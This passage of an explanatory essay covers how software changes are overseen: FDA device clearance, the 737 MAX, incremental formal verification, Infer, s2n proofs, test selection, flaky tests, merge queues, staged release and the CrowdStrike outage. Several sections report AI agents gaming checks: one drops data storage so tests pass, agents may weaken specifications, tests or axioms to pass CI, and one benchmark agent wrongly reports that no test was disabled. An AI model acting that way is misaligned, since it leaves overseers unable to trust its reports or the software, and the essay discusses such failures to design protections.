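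The FDA had accepted the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its head because each resembled a feature of some earlier device. But no earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". It resembles the two price changes that were each correct but together overcharged customers.

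They argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the high failure rate, which was evident in Australian registry data after nine months. A trial tests the finished device on patients, so its result does not depend on how good the predecessors were. One failed implant is weak evidence of how often such chains go wrong, since researchers have little reason to trace the predecessors of hips that worked. But it shows that a regulator can apply a comparison rule as written and still clear a dangerous product.

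Software teams can get a similar independent check by periodically reviewing the whole system. This gives the induction a new starting point and a chance to find faults that no single diff contained. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, and a full review after every 100 changes finds every fault. Then the chance that the program contains a serious fault introduced since the last review never rises above about 9.5%. The actual risk would be higher because real reviews miss some faults and take time to complete. Reviews also don't protect users who encounter a fault before it is found.

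### The Boeing 737 MAX

Teams can also order a full review whenever a change is large enough to need one, but someone has to recognise that it is. In 2017, Boeing obtained certification for the 737 MAX as another version of its long-established 737. The size and position of the engines had changed, which affected how the aircraft handled. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, but it was itself a major change because it could push the aircraft's nose down automatically.

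Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed minutes after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down. The FAA (2021) listed among the design's safety issues that MCAS used a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and that it could reset and repeat its commands. A bad reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

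In June 2019, the FAA convened a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel published its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had known too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and had been only partly involved in the oversight. The FAA was like a reviewer whose diff omits part of the change, and it could not judge the missing part however carefully it examined the rest.

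The people who use a product are part of its surroundings. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld key details from pilots as well as regulators. The panel's 12 recommendations included paying more attention to how pilots cope with increasing automation. Even if an aircraft handles much like its predecessor in normal flight, its pilots can still have to do something new when a sensor fails.

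The decision to certify the MAX as a change to an older design only partly explains the crashes. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The same people might still have missed the danger if they had certified the whole aircraft from scratch, under the same pressure and with the same gaps in what the FAA knew.

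## Can proofs be kept up to date as the program changes?

A reviewer who reads only a diff has to assume that the change affects only the code on the screen. Formal verification can let a computer check that assumption. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a person or tool then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A proof-checking program checks every step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

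But a proof, like an audit, describes one version of a program, and it would go out of date just as quickly if a team had to redo all of it after each merge. Incremental verification avoids this by reusing the parts of the proof that the change can't have affected.

### How function summaries limit the work

Programs consist largely of functions, named pieces of code that call one another. In incremental verification, each function has a summary of what it requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return. Take three functions from a hypothetical shop, with prices in whole cents:

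```python
def discount(customer):
    # requires:   nothing
    # guarantees: a whole number from 0 to 50
    return 20 if customer.years_as_member > 0 else 0

def final_price(price, customer):
    # requires:   price is 0 or more
    # guarantees: a whole number from 0 to price
    return price * (100 - discount(customer)) // 100

def charge(card, price, customer):
    # requires:   price is 0 or more
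    # guarantees: never takes a negative amount from the card
    card.take(final_price(price, customer))
```

(The `//` sign divides and rounds down.) The checker takes one function at a time. `discount` returns 20 or 0, and both are in the permitted range. To check `final_price`, the checker uses only the guarantee that the discount is between 0 and 50 percent, not the code inside `discount`. That guarantee means the customer pays between half the price and the full price. To check `charge`, it needs only the fact that `final_price` never returns less than zero.

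Suppose a programmer raises the members' discount from 20 to 30. The checker re-examines `discount`, finds that 30 is still in range, and stops. The proofs for the other two functions relied only on the summary, which hasn't changed, so they still hold. The checker would do the same amount of work if the program had 100,000 other functions.

A month later, the programmer decides to reward loyalty with five percent for each year of membership:

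```python
return 5 * customer.years_as_member
```

After 11 years the discount is 55 percent, so `discount` no longer meets its guarantee. The programmer could weaken the summary to "0 or more", but then the checker has to re-examine `final_price`, which calls `discount`. Its proof fails too, because a member of 21 years would get 105 percent off, making the price of a $100 item -$5. As with the invoice default, the error appears in a function that the diff doesn't contain.

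If the programmer caps the discount at 50, the original summary holds again and no caller needs rechecking. If the cap is 80, the summary changes and the checker must recheck `final_price`. But `final_price` still returns something between zero and the price, so its summary stays the same and `charge` doesn't need rechecking. A function's callers need rechecking only when its summary changes. That can still mean rechecking much of the program if most of it uses the altered function.

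### Proving that the new version matches the old one

Someone has to supply the guarantees to be proved, but Strichman and Godlin argue in *Regression Verification* that programmers of large systems can't realistically be expected to specify more than simple conditions, because describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it. They propose instead using the old version as the specification and proving that the new one behaves the same way.

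Strichman and Veitsman (2016), in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, treat two versions as partially equivalent if they produce equal outputs whenever they receive equal inputs and both finish. The equivalence is partial because a new version that runs forever on some input still passes for that input.

Suppose an agent tidies up the last line of `final_price`:

```python
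return price - price * discount(customer) // 100
```

The new line is algebraically the same as the old one, but it rounds down the discount instead of the price. For a 99-cent item at 30 percent off, the old line gives 69 cents and the new one gives 70. An equivalence checker could report this item as a counterexample, even though nobody ever wrote down how the shop rounds.

Godlin and Strichman write in the journal article *Regression verification* that this kind of proof needs no specification and is often easier to carry out. One reason is that the problem splits naturally into small parts. A tool described in Microsoft's abstract of a talk by Strichman pairs each function with its counterpart in the other version. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it treats both functions as the same black box wherever other functions call them, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

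Loops also become easier to reason about. Proving something about a loop usually requires an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, and finding one can be the hardest part of the proof. When comparing two similar versions of a program, an obvious candidate is that both loops hold the same values after each pass.

Strichman and Veitsman say that the effort of comparing two versions of a program depends on how much their behaviour differs, not on how long the programs are. A team that makes thousands of small changes to a very large program needs this. However, no method can settle the question for every pair of programs, so a tool will sometimes stop without an answer.

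A more common difficulty is that most changes, such as bug fixes and new features, are meant to alter what a function does. The new version then isn't equivalent to the old one, so the programmer has to say where the two should differ. For the rise from 20 to 30 percent, the claim to prove might be that customers who aren't members pay exactly what they paid before. This claim is also a specification, but it is one sentence long and concerns only the change.

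An even weaker claim is that a bug fix adds no new failures. Researchers have proved this automatically for fixes to buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) in code from programs such as Apache and sendmail, but only in extracts of about 50 to 100 lines. As with diff review, faults already in the old version remain.

### Infer at Facebook

Facebook's analysis tool Infer also avoids the need for written specifications. It works out the summaries itself and looks for faults that are wrong in almost any program, such as misuse of memory. O'Hearn, who helped develop Infer, writes in *Formal Reasoning* that such a tool can handle large programs because it analyses one function at a time. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that analyses of this depth can cope with codebases of 100 million lines.

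Volume mattered as well as size. Blackshear, Distefano and Villard (2017), in *Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI*, put Facebook's load at 100,000 commits (saved changes) a week, or about ten a minute. Anthropic's volume on its busiest day in September was only about twice Facebook's daily average back then.

The best-known result from Infer is that the timing of a warning affects whether developers fix the fault. According to the slides of O'Hearn's *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, in 2014 Facebook ran the analysis on merged code and gave developers the results as a batch, and they fixed about 0% of the reported faults. When the same analysis commented on diffs during review, they fixed about 70%. The slides give a later total of more than 100,000 bugs caught and fixed before they reached users.

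A blog summary of O'Hearn's *Continuous Reasoning* (2018) gives two reasons why developers ignored the batch. They didn't want to return to code from the week before, and it was hard to work out who should fix which fault. During review, however, the code's author is known and still has it in mind. O'Hearn calls the general approach "continuous reasoning", in which formal reasoning keeps pace with a changing codebase and follows the same repeated cycle as development.

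The 70% is the share of warnings that people acted on, not the share of bugs that Infer found. Distefano and colleagues say that designers of such tools have to balance missed bugs against reports that nobody acts on. A diff with no warnings may therefore still contain a fault of the kind Infer looks for. The difference between reporting faults in a batch and reporting them during review may also matter less for AI agents, which can work through a list of old faults overnight.

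### Amazon's s2n

Amazon went further with s2n, its library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It worked with the verification company Galois to prove that parts of the code compute exactly what their specifications require. The proofs cover a method for checking that nobody has altered a message (HMAC), a random number generator, and the handshake in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection. Since November 2016, CI has rerun the proofs on every change and pull request, alongside the ordinary tests.

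By the time the team published its results in 2018, CI had rerun the proofs 956 times, and people had needed to update them by hand three times. Each update was ready before reviewers finished with the code change that required it. Many of the 956 runs followed changes to code that the proofs don't cover, so the breakage rate for relevant changes was higher than 3 in 956. Even so, three repairs in about a year is very little upkeep for proofs that took around 14 months of engineering effort to build (three months each for HMAC and the random number generator, and eight for the handshake).

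The proofs lasted because the team arranged them in layers according to how often each layer changes. The top layer is the security property that nobody without the key can distinguish HMAC's output from random bits. The second is the official definition of HMAC, which had changed only once since 2002. The third is a more detailed specification written to resemble the code, and the last is the code itself. People wrote the proofs linking the upper layers largely by hand, and these rarely need updating. Only the link between the detailed specification and the code has to be checked after every change, and a tool does that automatically. The tool compares what a function computes with what the specification requires, so programmers can often rewrite the inside of a function without changing the proof.

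The team settled for less than a full proof so that the checks could run in CI. TLS messages can be up to 16 kilobytes long, and checking every length would take too long, so the HMAC proofs cover only the 108 combinations of six hash functions (which reduce a message to a short fingerprint), three key sizes and six message sizes. They run in ten minutes on average. They also assume that the hash functions are correct. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that, with the proofs rerun, "incorrect code cannot enter production", but the proofs rule out only errors within these limits. s2n is also a favourable case because it has fewer than 10,000 lines of code and a published standard that serves as the specification.

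### Why proofs break

A proof can fail because the code is now wrong, or because the code is still correct but the proof no longer fits it. If a proof deals with two cases and a programmer adds a harmless third, the proof fails until someone extends it. Renaming a function or reorganising a loop can also break a proof. In s2n, the proofs generally needed repair only when a change altered a function's inputs or the data it works on, and the usual fix was to add the new data to the proof and the specification.

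Somebody still has to find out which kind of failure has occurred, and each harmless failure makes the next one easier to dismiss. The s2n team warned that if proofs need updating too often, developers will disable or ignore them. The risk is greater when the people who write the proofs don't control the code. Contiki, an operating system for small connected devices, received more than 1,000 commits from 43 authors in 2018. Verifiers can't always persuade a project's developers to accept the verified code. If they can't, the proof covers a slightly different program from the one people use.

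Most teams have never had to keep a proof up to date, because writing the first one takes too much work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving just one property by hand, that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees.

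### What AI has changed

AI agents are well suited to this work because a proof checker gives them immediate and reliable feedback. The agent proposes a proof, and a checker such as Rocq or Lean either accepts it or shows where it fails, in which case the agent revises it and tries again. The agent's mistakes along the way do no harm, because only proofs that pass the checker's small core, called the kernel, are accepted. The same loop can repair an old proof after a code change, starting from the step that no longer works.

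*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) names AI coding as the main reason engineers have become interested in verification again. Agents make proofs easier to produce, and they also write programs that nobody fully understands, which gives people more reason to want a proof.

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026 from Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on verified software. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains such tests for many open-source libraries. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^48 inputs of just 20 bytes. Claude tried to prove that the tests would pass on every possible input.

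EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 compiled test programs, covering 123 libraries, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition that the code checks as it runs). The work took a few weeks. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and each program runs as a single thread with all its libraries built in.

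The proofs don't cover every use of a library, because a fuzz test calls only some of its functions and another program may call others. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs also leave out faults caused by several threads running at once, by libraries loaded while the program runs, and by hardware errors. Claude found no proof for some targets. For others, it had to patch bugs first, so the proof applies to the patched code and helps users only if the maintainers adopt the patch.

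The proofs also apply only to RISC-V chips, which few PCs, servers or phones use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, which is a stronger property. For most of the 123 libraries, what was proved is much closer to what Infer looks for than to what Amazon proved about s2n. Unlike Infer, though, the proofs rule out such faults within their limits.

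The published results cover particular builds and don't measure how well the proofs would survive a year of changes or how hard they would be to repair. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No human team could maintain that by hand. Because the proofs are about compiled programs, nobody needs to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. But working on compiled programs probably makes the proofs more fragile, since a new compiler version can rearrange the instructions even if the source code stays the same.

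If agents can write such proofs from scratch in weeks, though, a team may be able to discard a broken proof and have an agent write another. Category Labs wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work on a proof that took it four person-weeks, which would leave about one working day for people. This is an expectation, not a measurement, and even a day is long for a team that merges hundreds of changes in a morning. Neither the Anthropic project nor Category Labs reports the time and money needed to repair a proof after an ordinary change, which is the figure that matters for fast-changing software.

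### Who checks the specification?

Proofs that are easy to produce don't help if they prove the wrong thing. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the result still passed every test. Requiring a proof that stored data can always be retrieved would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of that requirement.

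Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that leaves the data unchanged would also satisfy it. To rule this out, the specification would also have to require a particular format or some reduction in size. Function summaries have the same gap. If the summary of `get_invoices` guarantees only that it returns the right customer's invoices, a version that omits the archived ones satisfies the summary but still makes the tax report wrong.

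Faults can also lie in the parts that a proof takes for granted. In an experiment on lean-zip, Claude searched for crashes without access to the theorems, so that it wouldn't give up on code it believed to be perfect. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code but did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. These results are strong evidence for the proved part of the program, but the rest may contain more bugs.

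The Ethereum Foundation lists what people still have to trust in the Lean proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. The list includes the theorem statements, any axioms (claims accepted without proof), and the tools that translated SP1's rules and the description of the RISC-V processor into Lean. Such descriptions and tools do contain mistakes. Researchers verifying xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, found 11 bugs in it, as well as one in the formal description of RISC-V and one in the tool that translated that description.

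Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing specifications and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a verification company that offers help with this, but Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a similar point about TLA+, a language for specifying system designs. People have to think of a property before they can verify it, and TLA+ can't express some of the properties they care about. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because people use the phrase to mean very different things.

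Agents add a risk because they can edit the specification. Suppose someone tells an agent to make the shop's failing check pass. The agent could fix the code by capping the discount, or it could delete the guarantee that `charge` never takes a negative amount and weaken the other summaries to match, in which case the shop would still pay its oldest customers. CI would pass either way. An agent could also add the conclusion it needs as an axiom.

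The remedy is to treat specifications and axioms as protected files, so that CI blocks any change to them until a person approves it. Reviewers then have much less to read if these files change as rarely as the definition of HMAC, but in a product that gains features every week, the specification will change every week too. Teams can also test whether a specification is strict enough by deliberately breaking the code, as the s2n team did with realistic mistakes, and checking that the proof fails.

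Another approach is to derive the specification from code that people already trust. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translation between proof languages. A tool generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, and an AI model must produce both the translation and a proof of that theorem. Theorem argues that this method applies more widely than it seems to, because many new features in a complex program mostly rearrange existing ones. As with regression verification, faults in the original carry over, and somebody must still specify whatever is really new.

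Anthropic's project shows how to check a specification by experiment. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. To test the specification, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases.

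### Can anyone prove things about a model?

Most of what people want from a trained model has no specification to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer that a checker could apply to every possible conversation. A model also has no functions with summaries that would limit how far the effects of a change spread. Proving that the new model is equivalent to the old one wouldn't help, because developers retrain a model to change its behaviour and can't list in advance every input on which it should differ.

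Teams can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds, and the company requires a person to approve any refund above $500. If the payment code enforces this rule, a proof can cover every request the model might make, including mistaken or malicious ones. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

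## What do automated tests and staged release catch?

Most software has no formal specification, so teams rely on tests and on what happens when the first users try a change. A test runs the program on one example and compares the result with the answer somebody expects. Take the new default in `get_invoices`, which left archived invoices out of a tax report. This test would catch it:

```python
def test_tax_due():
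    add_invoice(customer, tax=20)
    add_invoice(customer, tax=5, archived=True)
    assert tax_due(customer) == 25
```

With the new default, `tax_due` returns 20, so the test fails and CI blocks the change. If nobody had thought to include an archived invoice, the test would have passed, and the change would have gone on to a merge queue, a feature flag and a staged release. All three catch faults that tests miss, but they would probably miss this one too.

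### Choosing which tests to run

CI can follow the program's dependencies to find the tests a change might affect. The tax report calls `get_invoices`, so CI selects the report's tests when that function changes, even if the reviewer never opens the report. A small team can run all the selected tests.

Google originally tried to test every change separately but couldn't keep up, according to *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017). The number of test runs depended on the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and both were growing. If each grows tenfold, the number of test runs grows a hundredfold. Google's engineers and tools were adding a change every second on average, and its testing system carried out 150 million test runs a day. A single change could affect as many as 1.6 million test targets (a target is one test or a bundle of them).

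Nearly all of this work confirmed that nothing had broken. Of 5.5 million targets that a month of changes could have affected, only about 63,000 ever failed. The number of dependency steps between a target and a change was a good guide to whether the target might fail. If a report uses an invoice library and that library uses a database library, the report is two steps from the database code. Targets more than ten steps from a change hardly ever broke, and in a simulation, skipping them saved 42% of the computing resources without missing any breakages.

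Google has since moved from a fixed rule to prediction. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ranks test targets by how likely they are to have just broken, based on factors such as past failures and distance from the changed files. Running the top 25% found 85% of the breaking changes, compared with 56% for a random selection of the same size. Google runs these selections about every 20 minutes between its slower full cycles, so a later full cycle catches any breakage the model misses. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

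These checks run on code that engineers have already merged. Google limits testing before the merge to save time and machines. In three months of data, about 20,000 merged changes broke something, or more than 200 a day. That is a small share of the tens of thousands of changes Google merges daily, but other engineers were building on broken code for a while. The prediction model also goes out of date. It worked best when trained on three weeks of history, and older data made it worse.

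Coding agents increase the number of both code changes and tests. *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (Miller, 2026) describes using AI to expand the tests for a family of open-source tools until one project had 46 CI checks. CI is now the main bottleneck, and Miller is considering running fewer checks on each change. Anthropic also says its bottleneck has moved from writing code to source control, builds and CI. GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because of agents (GitHub, 2026).

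Some of the extra testing may be wasted. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) suggests that projects spend computing time testing agents' pull requests that can't all be merged because they conflict with one another, but the study measured the conflicts and not the computing time.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because a server responds slowly or two threads finish in an unexpected order. In one month of Google's data from 2016, about 40% of the test targets that had both passed and failed were flaky.

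Even a low rate of flakiness can produce far more false failures than real ones. Suppose a change triggers 500 tests, and each test fails once in 1,000 runs even when the code is correct. A good change then has a 39% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^500). If 10 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, about 390 good ones will fail alongside them. Only one failed change in 40 is then faulty, and engineers who see those odds will soon stop investigating failures.

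The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept the change if it passes the second time. In this example, that cuts false alarms to about one good change in 2,000. But it also hides real faults that show up only occasionally, and users will run into those faults too. If a timing bug makes its test fail one time in five, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and the rerun rule misses it 96%.

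Earlier research cited in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) found that 18% of test-suite runs failed and that 13% of those failures were flaky, so most of the failures were real. But the change under test doesn't always cause a real failure. Someone else may have already broken the shared code, for example. A flaky test can also affect several projects if they share it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, found that such tests affected 55% of 649 projects in OpenStack, a large family of open-source cloud software, and significantly increased the time spent on review.

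### What happens when a batch fails

The simplest merge queue retests one change at a time. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou gives the example of a team that can run two builds an hour but receives ten changes an hour. That team can't test each change separately, whatever order the queue is in.

The team can test several changes as a batch and merge them all if the batch passes. This works well while batches are small and faults are rare. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking a test, a batch of 10 passes 82% of the time, but a batch of 150 passes only 5% of the time and contains three bad changes on average.

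When a batch fails, the team has to find the faulty change. A common method is to test half the batch, then keep halving whichever part contains the fault. With 150 changes and one fault, this takes up to eight rounds, or four hours at half an hour per build. Finding several faults takes longer, and a flaky test can send the search into the wrong half. Meanwhile the good changes are held up, or, if the team merged before testing, everyone works from a broken version. Danjou, whose company sells merge queues, argues that merging first also throws away useful information. Before the merge, each change belongs to an agent with a goal and a plan, so a failure can go back to the agent that caused it, but after the merge any of the 150 changes could be at fault.

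In 2017 Google combined changes into a batch for testing about every 45 minutes at busy times, and infrastructure faults could delay results by up to nine hours. When a test passed in one batch and failed in a later one, any change in between that affected the test could have caused the failure. Today an automatic system searches for the change responsible, rerunning tests to allow for flaky results, and another system can undo that change. Engineers checked more than 250 of these reverts by hand and found that the search had identified the wrong change in five of them.

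Because of such errors, Google automatically reverts a change only if it breaks at least ten targets. Most breaking changes break fewer, so they still wait for a person. Kondareddy and colleagues note that the changes with the widest effects also do the most harm if left in place, so the rule automates the reverts that save the most work. The rule does little for a fault like the tax error, which might break only one test.

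The queue is also a single point of failure. At mabl (2026), which makes testing tools, the team has lost up to a day at a time to a broken merge queue while its agents sat idle.

### When agents change the tests

Agents can weaken tests as well as specifications. In the invoice example, changing one number is enough to make the failing test pass:

```python
    assert tax_due(customer) == 20
```

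CI now passes, but the tax report is still wrong. An agent may make this edit honestly, believing that the new default was meant to exclude archived invoices everywhere. Programmers often have to update tests when they deliberately change what a program does, so a rule against editing tests would block a lot of legitimate work.

An agent can also leave a test unchanged and pass it in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent did this when it sped up a database by no longer storing the data. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

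Agents can also miss tampering by others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a scripted colleague adds a file to the project and calls it harmless diagnostics. The file excludes a test that fails because of a real bug. In one transcript, the agent read a history showing that 12 tests passed and one failed before the file was added, and that 12 passed and none failed afterward. Without ever opening the file, the agent told its team that nobody had disabled a test and that it planned to merge. One transcript can't show how often agents make this mistake, but it does show that an agent's statement that "all tests pass" may be weak evidence that the code works.

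Counting the tests would have exposed the missing one, since the suite went from 13 tests to 12. CI can also run the old tests against the new code and list every test whose result or expected answer has changed, so that a person approves those edits separately. The CI configuration needs the same protection because it determines which tests run. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests only about four percentage points less often when the requests changed this configuration. This doesn't suggest that reviewers treat such changes as especially dangerous, but it is weak evidence about scrutiny, since the changes may have been good.

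### Releasing to a few users first

A team can merge a change but keep it switched off behind a feature flag until they are ready to release it. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, Google typically uses flags in project-specific code, not in common libraries. Each independent on/off flag doubles the number of possible versions of a program, so ten flags allow 1,024 versions, and nobody tests all of them.

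The team then turns the change on for a small share of users and compares their experience with everyone else's. The sensitivity of this comparison depends mostly on the amount of traffic. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and the team gives the new version to 1% of users. After 20,000 requests to the new version, the team expects about 20 errors if nothing is wrong and 40 if the error rate has doubled. The actual count varies by chance, so the team needs a threshold between the two. If it stops the release at 30 errors, it will stop a good version about 2% of the time and catch a doubling about 96% of the time.

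Those 20,000 requests are only 1% of the traffic, so the whole service has to handle two million. The table shows roughly how much traffic a team needs to detect other increases with similar reliability:

| New error rate (normally 0.1%) | Requests to the new version | Requests to the whole service | Wait at 1 million requests a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 700 | 70,000 | under 2 hours |
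| 0.2% | 20,000 | 2 million | 2 days |
| 0.15% | 68,000 | 6.8 million | 1 week |
| 0.11% | 1.5 million | 150 million | 5 months |

Small increases take so long to detect because the team has to distinguish them from ordinary variation. Detecting an increase a tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as many requests. Giving the new version to 10% of users instead of 1% would make every wait a tenth as long, but it would also expose ten times as many people to a bad release. Teams therefore usually widen the release in steps, looking for severe faults in the first step and milder ones later.

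False alarms are a bigger problem for a team that releases many times a day. At 50 releases a day, a 2% false alarm rate on a single measurement stops about one good release every day. If the team watches 20 independent measurements, each with that rate, a good release has about a one in three chance of triggering at least one alarm. The team can set stricter thresholds, but then each release needs more traffic. It can also put many changes in one release, but then it has to search for the change that caused an alarm, just as it would with a failed batch.

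Staged release can miss rare faults. Suppose a service has 10 million users and a fault affects one in a million of them. If the first stage includes 100,000 people, there is a 90% chance that the fault affects none of them. The first stage would need about three million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. Even then, the team might not notice the fault. If 100,000 people make ten requests each and 0.1% of requests normally fail, one extra error is hard to spot among about 1,000 others. After the full release, the fault will reach about ten users. That may be acceptable if it freezes their screens, but not if it shows them another patient's medical records.

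The tax error would also pass, even though it affects many customers. The report returns a wrong number instead of crashing, so the error rate stays at 0.1%. The team would notice the problem only by comparing the tax totals from the two versions, and someone who thought to do that would probably have written the test already.

### When a revert is enough

With staged release, oversight aims to limit how many people each fault affects and for how long, rather than to prevent every fault. For example, a fault that reaches 1% of users for an hour causes 1/2,400 as much exposure as one that reaches everyone for a day.

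For staged release to work, the harm must appear quickly in something the team measures, and the team must be able to undo it. GitHub (2026) describes an incident in April that met these conditions. A faulty mechanism for limiting requests delayed customers' automated jobs. Engineers detected the problem within 15 minutes and turned off the mechanism with a feature flag, and the waiting jobs then ran. Problems with AI models can also meet these conditions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

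On April 23, a fault in GitHub's merge queue began causing later merges to silently undo earlier ones. It occurred when the queue merged several pull requests as a group using a common method that combines each request's commits into one. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories.

Nothing crashed, so the damage was easy to miss. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the bad merges began at 16:05 UTC, and the company's first public notice came at 19:50. Customers' own tests may not have helped much, because if a merge removes both a new feature and its tests, the remaining tests can all pass.

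GitHub reverted its change, which stopped new damage but left the affected projects in the wrong state. No commits were lost, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that teams had to work out by hand what had disappeared and merge it again. Corrupted records in a bank or a hospital would be similarly hard to repair, and people may have already acted on them.

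GitHub blames agents for much of the load on its systems, but in its account of the incident it doesn't trace the merge-queue fault to AI-written code. The engineer who described outages to Chen and Stratton said they came from AI-generated code, but an interview is much weaker evidence than a company's published investigation.

A data leak fails the conditions in a different way. If a change accidentally removes a permission check, requests that used to fail will now succeed, so the error rate may even fall. By the time anyone notices, strangers may have copied the data. Other harms are reversible but slow to appear. A change that makes a lender's program reject slightly more good applicants might not show up in the accounts for a year, and by then thousands of later changes may depend on it, so reverting it could break them.

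Releasing in stages gives a company little protection unless it is willing to stop the rollout when measurements show a problem. GitHub (2026) was gradually moving its main program's traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud when a stability incident occurred on May 21. GitHub paused the move for about a month and missed its target.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there can crash the whole computer. The company updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the program, called the sensor, and by sending small configuration files that help existing sensors recognise new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

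The underlying fault was five months old. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a new type of detection rule to the sensor in February. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, because the sensor then never tried to read it. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for that input, and so did the first rules it sent to customers.

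On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did check the 21st value. A program that validates new rules had approved it, on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

The first rules had worked in the field, but none of them used the last input, so their success was not evidence that a rule using it would work. CrowdStrike also put every new sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests, which included fuzzing and deliberately introduced faults. But those tests used the configuration files that existed at the time, and the new files CrowdStrike sent afterwards changed the program's behaviour without changing the certified program itself.

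A staged release would have caught this fault easily because it was common and severe and appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed. The team would have had to watch for machines that went offline, though, since a crashed computer can't send an error report.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the correction couldn't reach computers that crashed before they could download it. Someone had to start many of those machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

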